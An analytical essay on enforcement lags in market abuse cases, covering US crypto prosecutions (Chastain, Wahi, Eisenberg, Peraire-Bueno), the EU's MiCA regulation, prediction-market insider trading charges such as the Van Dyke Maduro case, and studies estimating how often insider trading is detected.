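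Prosecutors charged Chastain with wire fraud and with laundering the proceeds. Wire fraud requires a scheme to take money or property, so they argued that the list of tokens OpenSea planned to feature was its property. They relied on the Supreme Court's 1987 Winans ruling, which treated the Wall Street Journal's unpublished columns as the newspaper's property. Prosecutors presumably avoided securities law so they would not have to prove that any of the tokens were securities, according to Duane Morris' *Second Circuit Narrows the Scope of Wire Fraud Statute* (2025).

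Prosecutors used the same approach against Wahi at Coinbase seven weeks later. Coinbase's chief executive said the company had investigated Wahi itself and reported him to the Justice Department, according to Fox News. The SEC took the harder route in its own lawsuit, alleging that at least nine of the crypto assets that Wahi's brother and friend had bought were securities.

The case against Avraham Eisenberg came fastest. Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform that ran on blockchain programs, with no staff to approve loans. On October 11, 2022, Eisenberg traded with himself in contracts tied to the price of the platform's token, MNGO, and bought MNGO on other exchanges to push the price up. It rose more than tenfold in under an hour. Mango's program counted his paper profit as collateral and let him borrow about $110 million in other people's crypto. Within days he announced that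 he had done it, called it legal and returned about $67 million. Police arrested him on December 26.

Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, commodities manipulation and commodities fraud, the last under Rule 180.1, which the CFTC had copied from securities law in 2011. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) calls it the first American case tied to crypto manipulation, but it was the first only for this kind of scheme. The CFTC had already sued the software entrepreneur John McAfee in March 2021 for buying tokens, promoting them to his Twitter followers and selling them.

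In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made about $25 million in 12 seconds with a method that depended on how Ethereum, a large blockchain, adds new transactions. Computers called validators take turns adding transactions in blocks. Most validators use a program called MEV-Boost, which lets specialists assemble the block. A go-between called the relay hides the block's contents until the validator has signed for it, so that the validator cannot exploit the trades inside. Many of those trades come from bots that buy a token just before another customer's order and sell it once that order has raised the price.

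According to prosecutors, the brothers offered trades as bait, and the bots committed about $25 million to buying thinly traded tokens. The brothers' validator then sent the relay a faulty signature that caused it to reveal the block early, and the brothers rearranged the block so that the bots bought the tokens but could not sell them. Prosecutors indicted the brothers in May 2024 for wire fraud and related conspiracies, alleging that they had deceived the bots' operators, although the bots made their money by getting in ahead of other people's orders.

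In October 2024 federal prosecutors in Boston charged 18 people and companies over fake trading volume. The FBI had created a token, NexFundAI, and three trading firms had agreed to fake trading in it. Another defendant, Gotbit, had sold the same service since 2018, and its founder had described the business in a press interview in 2019. Prosecutors relied on wire fraud law and the old ban on manipulating securities prices. They called these the first criminal charges against financial firms for wash trading in crypto. The SEC had already filed a civil suit over a similar service in September 2022.

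The table shows the case lag and the enforcement lag, both ending at the public charge. The lower figure for the enforcement lag starts at the defendant's first trade, and the upper figure starts at the earliest plausible date for abuse of that kind.

| Case | First known misconduct | Public charge | Case lag | Enforcement lag | Earliest plausible start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chastain | June 2021 | June 2022 | 12 months | 1.0 to 4.5 years | OpenSea opened, December 2017 |
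| Wahi | June 2021 | July 2022 | 13 months | 1.1 to 4.6 years | Bitcoin Cash listing, December 2017 |
| Eisenberg | October 2022 | December 2022 | 2.5 months | 0.2 to 2.9 years | Similar exploit of the lending platform bZx, February 2020 |
| Peraire-Bueno | April 2023 | May 2024 | 13 months | 1.1 to 1.7 years | MEV-Boost came into general use, September 2022 |
| Gotbit | 2018 | October 2024 | About 6 years | About 6 to 12 years | Suspicious buying at Mt. Gox, 2013 |

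In the first four cases, outsiders exposed the trading within hours or months, usually because anyone could read the blockchain. Fake volume was also public knowledge, but no particular victim complained, and the exchanges that hosted it often profited.

### How the cases fared in court

Most of the Coinbase defendants did not fight their cases for long. Ishan Wahi's brother Nikhil pleaded guilty less than two months after he was charged. The U.S. Department of Justice called his plea the first admission of guilt in a crypto insider trading case. Nikhil was sentenced to ten months in prison and Ishan to two years, according to Blockworks' *Former Coinbase Manager Sentenced to 2 Years in Prison*. Their friend Sameer Ramani never answered the SEC's lawsuit, and a court entered a default judgment against him in March 2024 (SEC, 2024).

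No appeals court has tested the charges against the Wahis. The SEC's lawsuit also did not resolve whether the nine tokens were securities. The brothers settled it in May 2023 without admitting that the tokens were securities, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC's Settlement in Wahi Brings an End to Its Extended Securities Claim* (2023).

Chastain fought the charges, and a jury convicted him in May 2023. Prosecutors pointed to Wahi's sentence and asked for 21 to 27 months in prison, but the judge gave him three months, according to Lee (2026), in *After Chastain Found Guilty of Insider Trading OpenSea NFTs then Reversed*. On July 31, 2025, a federal appeals court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had misinformed the jury about the law in two ways.

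The trial judge had said that OpenSea's secret could be its property even if it had no economic value to the company. The appeals court held that confidential business information counts as property under the wire fraud statute only if it has commercial value to its owner. The Journal sold its news, whereas OpenSea earned the same 2.5 percent fee on every sale and got nothing extra for featuring a token. The judge had also said that the jury could convict Chastain for departing from "fundamental honesty and fair play", which would have let it treat merely unethical conduct at work as fraud.

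The errors probably mattered, because the jury had asked whether the information could be confidential if Chastain thought so but Devin Finzer, one of OpenSea's founders, did not. Finzer had testified that he had not thought about the question before the scandal. José Cabranes, one of the three appeals judges, dissented in part, arguing that the earlier rulings had never required a separate showing of commercial value, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chastain*.

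Prosecutors decided against a second trial and agreed in January 2026 to drop the case after a month. They took into account that Chastain had served his sentence and would forfeit about $47,000 in crypto. Roy (2026) reported in *US drops case against ex-OpenSea executive in NFT insider trading probe* that he could also seek repayment of his $50,000 fine. The charges ended on February 18, 2026, more than four and a half years after his first trades.

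Eisenberg's jury convicted him on all three counts in April 2024. Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict on May 23, 2025, on two unrelated grounds, the first of which was the place of trial. American prosecutors must try a case in a district where an essential part of the crime happened. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, but prosecutors tried him in Manhattan. They pointed to a vendor's staff there who had helped an exchange identify the manipulation, and to an investor in Poughkeepsie, New York, who could not withdraw his tokens. The judge held that neither was an essential part of the crime, according to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025). This defect had nothing to do with crypto, and prosecutors could still retry the two commodities counts in another district.

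The second ground concerned the fraud itself, and it led the judge to acquit Eisenberg of wire fraud. Fraud requires a false statement that matters. Mango had no terms of service, and nothing at trial showed that using its "borrow" button obliged anyone to repay. The platform also measured the value of his collateral automatically, so he had not told it anything untrue.

Prosecutors appealed in December 2025, arguing that the word "borrow" ordinarily implies repayment and that Mango's user guide said borrowers had to pay interest, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They also compared Mango's program to the software that banks use to approve loans. This is a good argument, because a borrower who tricks a bank's software has still tricked the bank. But Mango's users, unlike a bank's customers, did not sign a contract.

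The "code is law" defence, which holds that anything a program permits is legal, helped Eisenberg only with his conduct on Mango. Subramanian judged his purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, according to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025).

The Peraire-Bueno brothers went to trial in autumn 2025. After three weeks of highly technical evidence and three days of deliberation, the jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on November 7, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). Nobody seriously disputed what the brothers had done. According to Blockworks, the jurors had to decide who, if anyone, the brothers had defrauded.

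Clarke acquitted both men on November 16, 2026. She found that they had made no false statement that mattered and that their trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge clears MIT-educated brothers of $25 million cryptocurrency heist charges* (2026). *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that she described Ethereum as an adversarial environment without terms of use and compared the case to Eisenberg's. She said she was not ruling on whether the brothers had behaved morally or had broken some other law. Crypto lawyers welcomed the decision because the prosecution's theory would have let the government decide how an honest validator must behave.

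The acquittal is probably final because a 1977 Supreme Court ruling bars prosecutors from appealing when a judge acquits a defendant after the jury has deadlocked. They could appeal in Eisenberg's case because a jury had convicted him and a higher court could restore that verdict.

| Defendant | Legal ground for the reversal or acquittal | Could a similar case succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Chastain | The jury could convict over information with no commercial value | Yes, if the employer's secret has commercial value |
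| Eisenberg, commodities counts | Trial in the wrong district | Yes, in the right district |
| Eisenberg, wire fraud | No false statement to the platform | Yes, if the platform's terms forbid the conduct |
| Peraire-Bueno | No false statement to the victims | Hard without a new rule |

An exchange's listing schedule probably passes the Chastain test, since new tokens bring the exchange trading fees. For that reason, and because of the guilty pleas, the Wahi convictions look safer than Chastain's.

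### What the quick charges cost

Prosecutors saved years by using wire fraud law, but its reach was uncertain until judges ruled on it. In the cases that went to trial, those rulings came about 29 to 38 months after the charges, so part of the delay came after the first case instead of before it. Insider trading in shares followed the same course. The Supreme Court overturned Vincent Chiarella's conviction in 1980 and did not settle the misappropriation theory until 17 years later.

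The law also changed while these cases were under way. In May 2023, the month of Chastain's verdict, the Supreme Court ruled in an unrelated case that the wire fraud statute covers only traditional property interests. The appeals court relied heavily on that ruling. The outcome was therefore partly bad luck for prosecutors, who had charged Chastain a year earlier and could not have known exactly where the Supreme Court would draw the line.

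In the early cases, Chastain still lost his job and went to prison, and the Wahis served longer sentences. Any exchange employee who read the news in 2022 learned that blockchain records can identify a trader years later. That may have deterred some of them, but nobody has measured the effect. The rulings since 2025 could encourage skilled programmers who look for flaws in platforms with no terms of service.

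### Europe wrote the rules first

The European Commission proposed a regulation on crypto markets in September 2020, before any of the four well-known American cases began. The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) became law in 2023, and its market abuse rules, which ban insider dealing, the unlawful disclosure of inside information and market manipulation, took effect on December 30, 2024. For the most serious breaches, member states must set the maximum fine for individuals at €5 million or more.

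The wording avoids several problems that defeated the American cases. It defines inside information as precise, unpublished information that would probably move a token's price, and regulators need not show that the information was anyone's property or had commercial value to an employer. Manipulation includes trades that push a price to an artificial level, whether or not the trader lied to a platform. Firms that arrange trades must also report suspicious activity, including oddities in how a blockchain's validators process transactions.

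MiCA would probably still not have covered Chastain's trades, because it generally excludes unique non-fungible tokens. Its abuse rules apply only to crypto assets that trade on a platform licensed in the EU or for which admission to trading on one has been requested. It is unclear whether the Peraire-Buenos' tactics would count as manipulation, since the reporting duty mentions validators but the ban on manipulation does not.

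The regulation has yet to produce a landmark insider dealing or manipulation case. This is weak evidence of how well it works, because existing crypto firms could keep operating under national rules until as late as July 1, 2026, and national regulators have had little time to collect reports from the newly licensed firms. For forecasting, the EU is best treated as a censored case, since the wait for a prominent first case has lasted almost two years and has not ended.

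A specific rule can lead to charges quickly, as in South Korea. Its law against unfair crypto trading took effect in July 2024, and prosecutors brought their first price manipulation case under it six months later, in January 2025. In the United States, the first spoofing case came two years after the ban on spoofing.

### American law and staffing since 2025

Congress has passed one major crypto law, the GENIUS Act of July 2025. It regulates stablecoins, tokens that aim to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, and does not address insider trading or manipulation of other tokens. The House passed a broader bill, the CLARITY Act, that same month. It would put the CFTC in charge of everyday trading in most tokens and require exchanges to monitor their markets. Senate committees were still working on their own versions in January 2026. Any bill that does not pass both houses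 before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

Under the older law, the CFTC can punish fraud and manipulation in crypto trading, but it does not license the exchanges where people simply buy and sell tokens. It therefore does not routinely see their trading records, as it does in the futures markets, where CME Group's staff helped it find Arya Motazedi.

The agencies have also reduced their specialist staff. The SEC expanded its crypto enforcement unit to 50 positions in 2022, then replaced it in February 2025 with a unit of about 30 that also handles other technology cases. In April 2025 the Justice Department disbanded its National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Team. In the same order, it told prosecutors to focus on people who defraud crypto investors. It also told them to avoid charges that require proving a token is a security or a commodity if they could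 use another charge, such as wire fraud, which the Chastain ruling narrowed three months later.

Prosecutors still pursue crypto cases. After the order, they tried the Peraire-Buenos and appealed the Eisenberg ruling. Gotbit's founder pleaded guilty in March 2025 and received eight months in prison, and the firm gave up about $23 million. But Washington has also stopped at least one large fraud case. In July 2026 the deputy attorney general's office ordered local federal prosecutors to drop charges against Matthew Goettsche, whom they had indicted in 2019 over an alleged $722 million Ponzi scheme, according to FOX LA's *Federal prosecutors to drop charges against alleged mastermind* (2026). The July order called for a dismissal with prejudice, which prevents prosecutors from bringing the same charges again.

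## Why did prediction markets see insider trading cases within months?

On April 23, 2026, American prosecutors charged a soldier with using military secrets to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which US forces had carried out 110 days earlier. By contrast, the CFTC took more than four years to bring its first insider trading case under Rule 180.1, one of the rules it used against the soldier. But the charges came almost six years after the opening of Polymarket, the site where he allegedly placed his bets, and outsiders had long suspected that insiders were trading there.

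Event contracts usually pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 25 cents implies a 25 percent chance. Kalshi, which opened in 2021, holds a CFTC licence and verifies its customers' identities. Polymarket opened in 2020 and records its trades on a public blockchain. In January 2022 Polymarket paid the CFTC $1.4 million for offering event contracts without a licence and agreed to keep Americans off its platform. In November 2025 it received permission to return to the United States through a separate, licensed exchange, but the offshore platform kept running.

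### The soldier and the Maduro contracts

Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a Special Forces master sergeant, began helping to plan the raid around December 8, 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*. He had signed agreements never to reveal classified information about military operations. He has pleaded not guilty, and this account is the government's.

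He first applied for an account on December 24 at a CFTC-licensed exchange that also offered contracts on Maduro's removal. He contacted customer support on three days but could not open one, according to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). On December 26 he moved about $35,000 from his bank to an American crypto exchange and created a Polymarket account. He reached the offshore platform through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, according to Meister, Griswold and colleagues' *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier*.

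Starting on December 27, Van Dyke made about 13 bets, each that one of four things would happen by January 31: US forces would be in Venezuela, the United States would invade, President Trump would invoke war powers, or Maduro would be out. Most traders thought these events unlikely. From December 29 until the early hours of January 3, a share in the contract on Maduro's removal cost less than 13 cents, apart from a brief spike to about 22 cents the night before the raid. Trump announced the capture at 4:21 a.m., and within four minutes the price jumped from 37.5 cents to 95.5 cents.

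The Justice Department puts Van Dyke's profit at $409,881, and the CFTC puts it at more than $404,000. Sources give his stake as either $33,034 or $33,934. Either way, he made about $12 for every dollar he bet, so he must have paid less than eight cents a share on average.

He withdrew most of the money that day and sent it to a foreign crypto vault, then moved it to a new brokerage account. Reports of odd trading in the Maduro contracts appeared in the press and on social media soon after the announcement. On January 6 he asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming he had lost access to his email. Polymarket has said it flagged his trading to the authorities and worked with investigators, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026).

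The charges came 110 days after the raid and 117 days after his first bet. By either count, the case lag is among the shortest in the markets covered so far, though Avraham Eisenberg's arrest over the Mango Markets trades came faster.

### Are event contracts swaps?

Three of the five criminal counts come from the Commodity Exchange Act. Two of them use the Eddie Murphy rule, the 2010 ban on trading on confidential government information, which neither the Justice Department nor the CFTC had used before. The third is fraud under Rule 180.1, on the theory that Van Dyke breached a duty of confidentiality to the Army. The CFTC's civil suit makes the same three claims.

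All of this assumes that Van Dyke was trading swaps. The statute's definition of a swap includes contracts whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". The CFTC argues that Maduro's fall could affect the price of crude oil, Venezuelan government bonds and the country's currency, the bolívar.

Van Dyke's lawyer, Daniela Manzi, told the court in October, "This is gambling, not hedging" (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). She argued that a swap must be directly connected to an economic outcome, and that Maduro's removal was not. Judge Margaret Garnett asked her to consider Venezuela's oil wealth.

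Manzi's argument is weak for these particular contracts, because investors care who governs an oil exporter. It is much stronger for event contracts in general. Almost anything, including a basketball game, could have some economic consequence, so the government's reading might turn most bets into swaps. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether event contracts are swaps, and one has stopped New Jersey from regulating Kalshi's sports contracts. According to Tupikova (2026), in *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*, prosecutors say that the Maduro contracts are "inherently economic" and would count as swaps even under the test of another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit.

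Whether event contracts are swaps also determines who regulates the industry. The CFTC has exclusive authority over swaps, which is the exchanges' main defence against state gambling laws. In September, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Polymarket and called it an "illegal, unlicensed gambling operation". If courts decide that event contracts are bets, not swaps, states will find it easier to shut the exchanges down, but federal enforcers will lose their best legal tools against insiders who trade there. That probably helps explain why the CFTC asked to file its own arguments against dismissing the criminal case, a request reported in Law360's *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet*.

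Wire fraud, the fourth count, doesn't depend on the definition of a swap, but the defence argued that Van Dyke had defrauded nobody and that a court could never work out whom he should repay. The federal appeals court that covers Manhattan also ruled in 2022 that a health agency's confidential plans were not property under the fraud statutes, and prosecutors would have to get around that ruling if they treated the raid plans as the government's property. They do have one advantage they lacked against Eisenberg. Mango had no terms of service, whereas Polymarket's users, as Garnett pointed out, must agree not to trade on inside information. The fifth count, for moving the proceeds, depends on proving that the money came from a crime.

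Garnett refused to dismiss the charges and left the swap question for trial. Lawyers chose a jury on December 7, 2026, and expected to give opening statements the next day, according to Fisher (2026), in *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet*. The CFTC's civil suit has not produced a judgment.

Van Dyke's lawyers have suggested that he could have relied on public information, without conceding that he made the trades. Garnett has barred them from arguing that he is innocent because he never disclosed any secrets. The nondisclosure agreements forbade him to reveal the plans, but the insider trading laws prohibit trading on them even if he kept them secret.

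### The other cases of 2026

Earlier actions qualify the claim that Van Dyke's was the first case. In February, Israeli prosecutors indicted a military reservist and a civilian under security and bribery laws over Polymarket bets on Israeli military operations. Kalshi also announced its own sanctions before the American charges.

On February 25, Kalshi published two disciplinary cases. A candidate for governor of California had bet about $200 on himself, and Kalshi fined him a little over $2,000 and banned him for five years. An editor for the YouTube star MrBeast had bet about $4,000 on contracts about the channel, and Kalshi made him pay about $20,000 and suspended him for two years. No American exchange had taken public action of this kind over an event contract before, according to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*. The CFTC issued an advisory the same day reminding exchanges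 of their own duty to police their markets.

The candidate's case shows that an exchange can go further than the law. He probably broke no promise of secrecy by betting on his own campaign, so Rule 180.1 might not have applied to him. Levin and colleagues note that some exchanges forbid conduct that the government could not prosecute. In April, Kalshi suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races.

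Also in February, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. The company didn't name the employee or describe the trades. Polymarket lists contracts on when AI companies will release products and which one will have the best model, and many employees know the answers early. The data firm Unusual Whales told the magazine that it had found 77 suspicious positions in OpenAI-related contracts since March 2023, in 60 wallets. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a web browser, 13 new wallets bet more than $300,000 on the right outcome. These patterns don't prove that OpenAI's staff owned the wallets. The dismissal doesn't count as a first case here because it was a private sanction by an employer.

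On May 27 prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a security engineer at Google. He allegedly made more than $1 million on Polymarket by using internal search data to bet on Google's "Year in Search" rankings, breaching his duty to his employer. The CFTC also sued him. Google published the rankings in early December 2025, so the charges came nearly six months after the bets paid out.

George Santos, a former congressman, faced a different accusation after trading contracts related to the State of the Union, the president's annual address to Congress. The CFTC found that he had made misleading public statements about his travel plans in order to move the price in favour of whatever position he held, according to Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading*. He settled on July 31, about five months after the speech. The scheme didn't require stolen information, because Santos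 knew his own plans and could change them.

In August a White House teleprompter operator, whose job involves seeing the president's speeches before he gives them, faced insider trading allegations. News also emerged that month that Polymarket had referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). In September an employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faced charges over Polymarket bets on companies the firm audited (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). Contracts on a company's earnings are close to ordinary share trading, and by the end of October the SEC was watching them for insider trading and fraud (Stephanie, 2026, *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading*).

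The CFTC finished two rules late in 2026. One, announced on November 23, brings event contracts into the futures reporting system from January 29, 2027, and makes exchanges collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). The other, approved on December 4, sets up a 90-day review of contracts that involve war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or unlawful activity. The agency can block those it finds contrary to the public interest (EconoTimes, 2026, *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*). A contract on whether the United States will invade Venezuela seems an obvious candidate for review. Neither rule would do much about an American who uses a virtual private network to reach an offshore platform.

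### A longer clock

Insiders had probably been trading on Polymarket for years before the raid. Some traders reportedly made about $1.2 million by betting ahead of the Iranian missile attack on Israel in October 2024. If they had inside knowledge, the enforcement lag is at least a year and a half. If the earliest suspicious OpenAI trades were insider trading, the lag is about three years.

| Starting event | Time to the charges against Van Dyke, April 23, 2026 |
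|---|---|
| Polymarket opens, June 2020 | 5.8 years |
| First suspicious trades in OpenAI contracts, March 2023 | 3.1 years |
| Suspicious trades before the attack on Israel, October 2024 | 1.6 years |
| Van Dyke's first bet, December 27, 2025 | 0.3 years |

"Months" and "years" differ mostly because the bottom row is a case lag, while the other rows estimate the enforcement lag. Counting from Polymarket's opening gives a generous upper limit on the lag, since the platform was small at first. But counting from older prediction sites such as Intrade, which closed in 2013, would make the starting date much earlier.

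Kalshi's first public sanctions came about four and a half years after it opened. The company says it opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first quarter of 2026 alone (ABC News, *Survival is at stake*, 2026). Some of the increase must come from more trading, so it doesn't show that a larger share of bets was suspicious.

### Looking for insiders on the blockchain

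Polymarket's trades are public, so researchers can search all of them for signs of inside information. Two 2026 studies that did this produced very different counts.

Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, scored each pairing of a wallet and a market on five signs:

- how large the bet was compared with other people's bets in that market
- how large it was compared with the trader's usual bets
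- how profitable it was
- how close to the event the trader placed it
- how far the trader bet in only one direction

One study flagged about 210,000 pairings. The flagged traders won about 70 percent of the time and made about $143 million in "anomalous profit", the study's term.

That total is an estimate of how much money well-timed traders made, and only part of it can have come from insiders. The score counts profit as a warning sign, so the flagged bets would have an unusually high success rate even if everyone on Polymarket were honest. Using timing as a warning sign can also flag honest traders, because they too buy just before an event when public signs of it appear.

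Roberto Gómez-Cram and his co-authors studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. They compared each account's actual profit with what it would have made if a coin toss had decided whether it bought or sold. Only about 3 percent of accounts did so well that luck was unlikely to explain it, and their trades caused most of the movement in prices towards the right answer. The researchers separately flagged 1,950 accounts, or about one in 880, as possible insiders.

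The main objection to both studies is that skilled traders look a lot like insiders, since both bet heavily, early and in the right direction. Roughly 50,000 accounts, or 3 percent of the 1.72 million, are skilled. A test for insiders that wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would flag 500 honest people, about a quarter of the number that Gómez-Cram and his colleagues flagged. It would also miss some insiders who bet small amounts or spread their bets over several wallets.

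Van Dyke's account had most of the features that such tests look for. It was a day old when he began betting, he backed the same side every time and he won at long odds. Yet a newcomer who had followed the American military build-up in the Caribbean and bet boldly would have left much the same record. His lawyers make essentially this argument about the information he used. Unlike the researchers, investigators have evidence of what Van Dyke knew and what he had promised his employer.

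If, as Gómez-Cram's results suggest, a small, well-informed minority makes prediction markets accurate, some of that accuracy may come from insiders. Defenders of looser rules for these markets can cite this as a benefit of insider trading, but it doesn't compensate the traders who sold to Van Dyke at eight cents.

### Why the charges came so quickly

Prosecutors didn't have to wait for a new law, because the Eddie Murphy rule and Rule 180.1 had both been in force since 2011. On the government's reading, those rules covered event contracts when Polymarket opened in 2020, but nobody used them there for almost six years. The existing rules made a quick case possible, but they don't explain why the first one came in 2026 and not in 2024.

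Public transaction records have the same limitation. They helped outsiders spot the Maduro trades within hours, as they had helped critics of Coinbase and OpenSea. But the trades before the attack on Israel were on the same public blockchain, and no public charges over Polymarket bets followed anywhere for at least 16 months. A blockchain shows that a wallet made a suspicious bet, but investigators still have to find out who owns the wallet. In Van Dyke's case, the money had come from his personal bank account through a crypto exchange account he had opened in 2017.

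Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, also argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). His company's record suggests that knowing who the customers are matters more. Kalshi matches traders' names against public lists, which an outsider with a list of wallets couldn't do. The lists include campaign finance records that show who works for a candidate, and Kalshi says these checks have prevented hundreds of cases of insider trading.

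Politics changed between 2024 and 2026, and political embarrassment probably led prosecutors to bring the Van Dyke case sooner. Van Dyke allegedly profited from a secret American raid in which he and his fellow soldiers risked their lives, and the acting attorney general and the head of the FBI both commented on the charges. After the Maduro trades became news, Jay Clayton, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, said in February 2026 that he expected to bring cases over prediction markets, and the CFTC's enforcement director later made them a priority.

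It can't be the whole explanation, because Spagnuolo's case took less than six months and concerned a list of popular Google searches. But his trades had also attracted public attention, and by May the Manhattan prosecutors already had the Van Dyke case under way, which may have sped up his.

The exchanges' own position changed even more. In October 2024 Polymarket had no American licence to lose, and its agreement with the CFTC required it to turn Americans away. By January 2026 it had recently won permission to return. It also needed political support in Washington, since its business depends on persuading courts that the CFTC should regulate event contracts. Reporting a suspicious trader did it little harm and helped to show that federal oversight worked. Kalshi's head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, calls insider trading his company's "No. 1 priority", at a time when Congress is threatening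 a crackdown.

The exchanges' fear of losing their licences explains the timing better than the rule or the blockchain, neither of which changed from 2020 to 2026. That fear can't be fully separated from political pressure, since much of what the exchanges feared was a political reaction. This explanation also relies heavily on the companies' own accounts. Polymarket says it flagged Van Dyke, but journalists and social media users were already discussing the trades soon after the raid, so the authorities might have found him anyway.

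An exchange that polices insiders to protect its licence also has reasons to be selective. It earns fees on trades, and it can only catch the people it chooses to investigate. Kalshi's first published cases involved small sums and traders with an obvious link to the event. Cases are harder when the people involved aren't publicly known. Observers noticed this year that Kalshi's bettors had predicted the winner of the television show *Survivor* with remarkable accuracy. Producers film it months before it airs, so many people know the result and could pass it to a friend.

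Suspicious trading has also continued since the charges. In October, Kalshi was examining a handful of small long-shot bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026). The bettors may have guessed well. If they were insiders, the case against a soldier facing up to 20 years in prison did not deter them.

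## How much abuse is caught, and how long does one case take?

Every delay measured so far comes from a case that was caught, but researchers have also tried to estimate how much abuse goes uncaught. One careful estimate is that about one in seven instances of insider trading before American takeovers leads to a charge, although the same data could support a rate of more than one in four. In lawsuits over options trading, the SEC's first filing comes nearly two years after the trade on average.

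### Unusual trading before takeovers

A company that takes over another usually pays well above the market price, so the target's shares jump when the bid becomes public. Someone who knows about the bid beforehand can profit by buying the shares, but call options can multiply the gain. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date. If a share trades at $30 and the right to buy it for $35 within the next month costs 20 cents, a $40 bid would make that right worth about $5.

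Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam (2017), in *Informed Options Trading prior to Takeover Announcements*, looked for signs of such purchases before 1,859 American takeovers announced from 1996 to 2012. For each target, they estimated normal options trading volume from earlier months and compared it with volume in the 30 days before the announcement. Volume was abnormally high before 467 takeovers, or 25 percent. Their test wrongly flags about 5 percent of ordinary cases, so it would have flagged about 93 takeovers by chance alone.

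They then looked for innocent explanations. News or rumours had preceded 40 of the 467 deals. Directors, officers and large shareholders must report their own options trades, and none had made any in those 30 days. They also set aside deals in which the target's shares had moved or traded unusually, since options traders might have been reacting to the stock market. That left 236 deals, or 13 percent of the sample, with no public explanation. The true number could be higher, because this last step would also remove deals in which insiders bought both shares and options.

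The SEC sued over insider trading in 154 of the 1,859 deals, or 8.3 percent. It sued over 43 of the 467 deals flagged for abnormal volume (9.2 percent) and 111 of the other 1,392 (8 percent). If abnormal volume were a reliable sign of insider trading, the gap between those two rates should be much wider. Comparing the 8.3 percent with the 25 percent of deals that were flagged therefore doesn't show that the SEC catches a third of insider trading.

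The SEC may have overlooked suspicious options trading, or many insiders may trade too little to make total volume unusual. There is good evidence for the second explanation. The SEC alleged illegal options trades in 90 of the deals, and volume had been normal before at least 47 of them. The 25 percent therefore measures unusual trading, not crimes. Patrick Augustin similarly said of an earlier draft, "We quantify. We don't judge," according to IR Impact's *Shining a light on insider trading during M&A* (2014).

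### Estimating detection and commission together

Patel and Putniņš (2021), in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, started from the cases that enforcers had brought. They collected American insider trading cases filed from 2000 to 2017, which covered 365 takeovers and 88 quarterly earnings announcements. The takeover cases amounted to 5.44 percent of the 6,712 takeovers in their data. That figure is the product of two unknowns:

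share of takeovers with a case = V × D

V is the share of takeovers that insiders traded ahead of, and D, the detection rate, is the chance that enforcers detect and charge that trading. A product of 5.44 percent could mean that insider trading is rare and enforcers catch nearly all of it (6 percent × 91 percent), or that it is common and they catch very little (54 percent × 10 percent).

To separate the two, Patel and Putniņš used detection-controlled estimation, which has one equation for whether someone trades illegally and another for whether enforcers catch them. The method works best with factors that affect only one of the two. For example, a jump in price and volume just before an announcement can alert regulators, but it comes too late to influence an insider's decision to trade. A busy market tempts insiders because it hides their trades, and the researchers assumed that it does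 not otherwise affect detection. A computer then finds the weights for all the factors that best fit which announcements had a case and which did not.

| | Takeovers | Earnings announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Share preceded by insider trading (V) | 19.8% (16.2–22.8%) | 5.1% (3.1–8.9%) |
| Detection rate (D) | 13.8% (12.0–15.8%) | 14.3% (11.1–16.6%) |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. They understate the uncertainty because they are calculated as if the model's assumptions were true. The estimates changed little when Patel and Putniņš relaxed those assumptions one at a time. However, the correlation between their yearly estimates and the SEC's count of informal inquiries into suspicious trading was only about 0.3.

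The takeover estimates are also not fully consistent. Multiplying the two averages gives 2.7 percent, half the actual 5.44 percent. The researchers put the model's figure at 3 to 4 percent and considered that close enough. If insiders did trade before 19.8 percent of takeovers, as they estimate, the number of cases implies a detection rate of about 28 percent. A range of 14 to 28 percent is therefore safer than either figure alone.

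Other abuses may be much harder to catch. Patel and Putniņš cite an earlier estimate by Putniņš and a colleague that enforcers prosecuted only about one in 300 manipulations of closing share prices.

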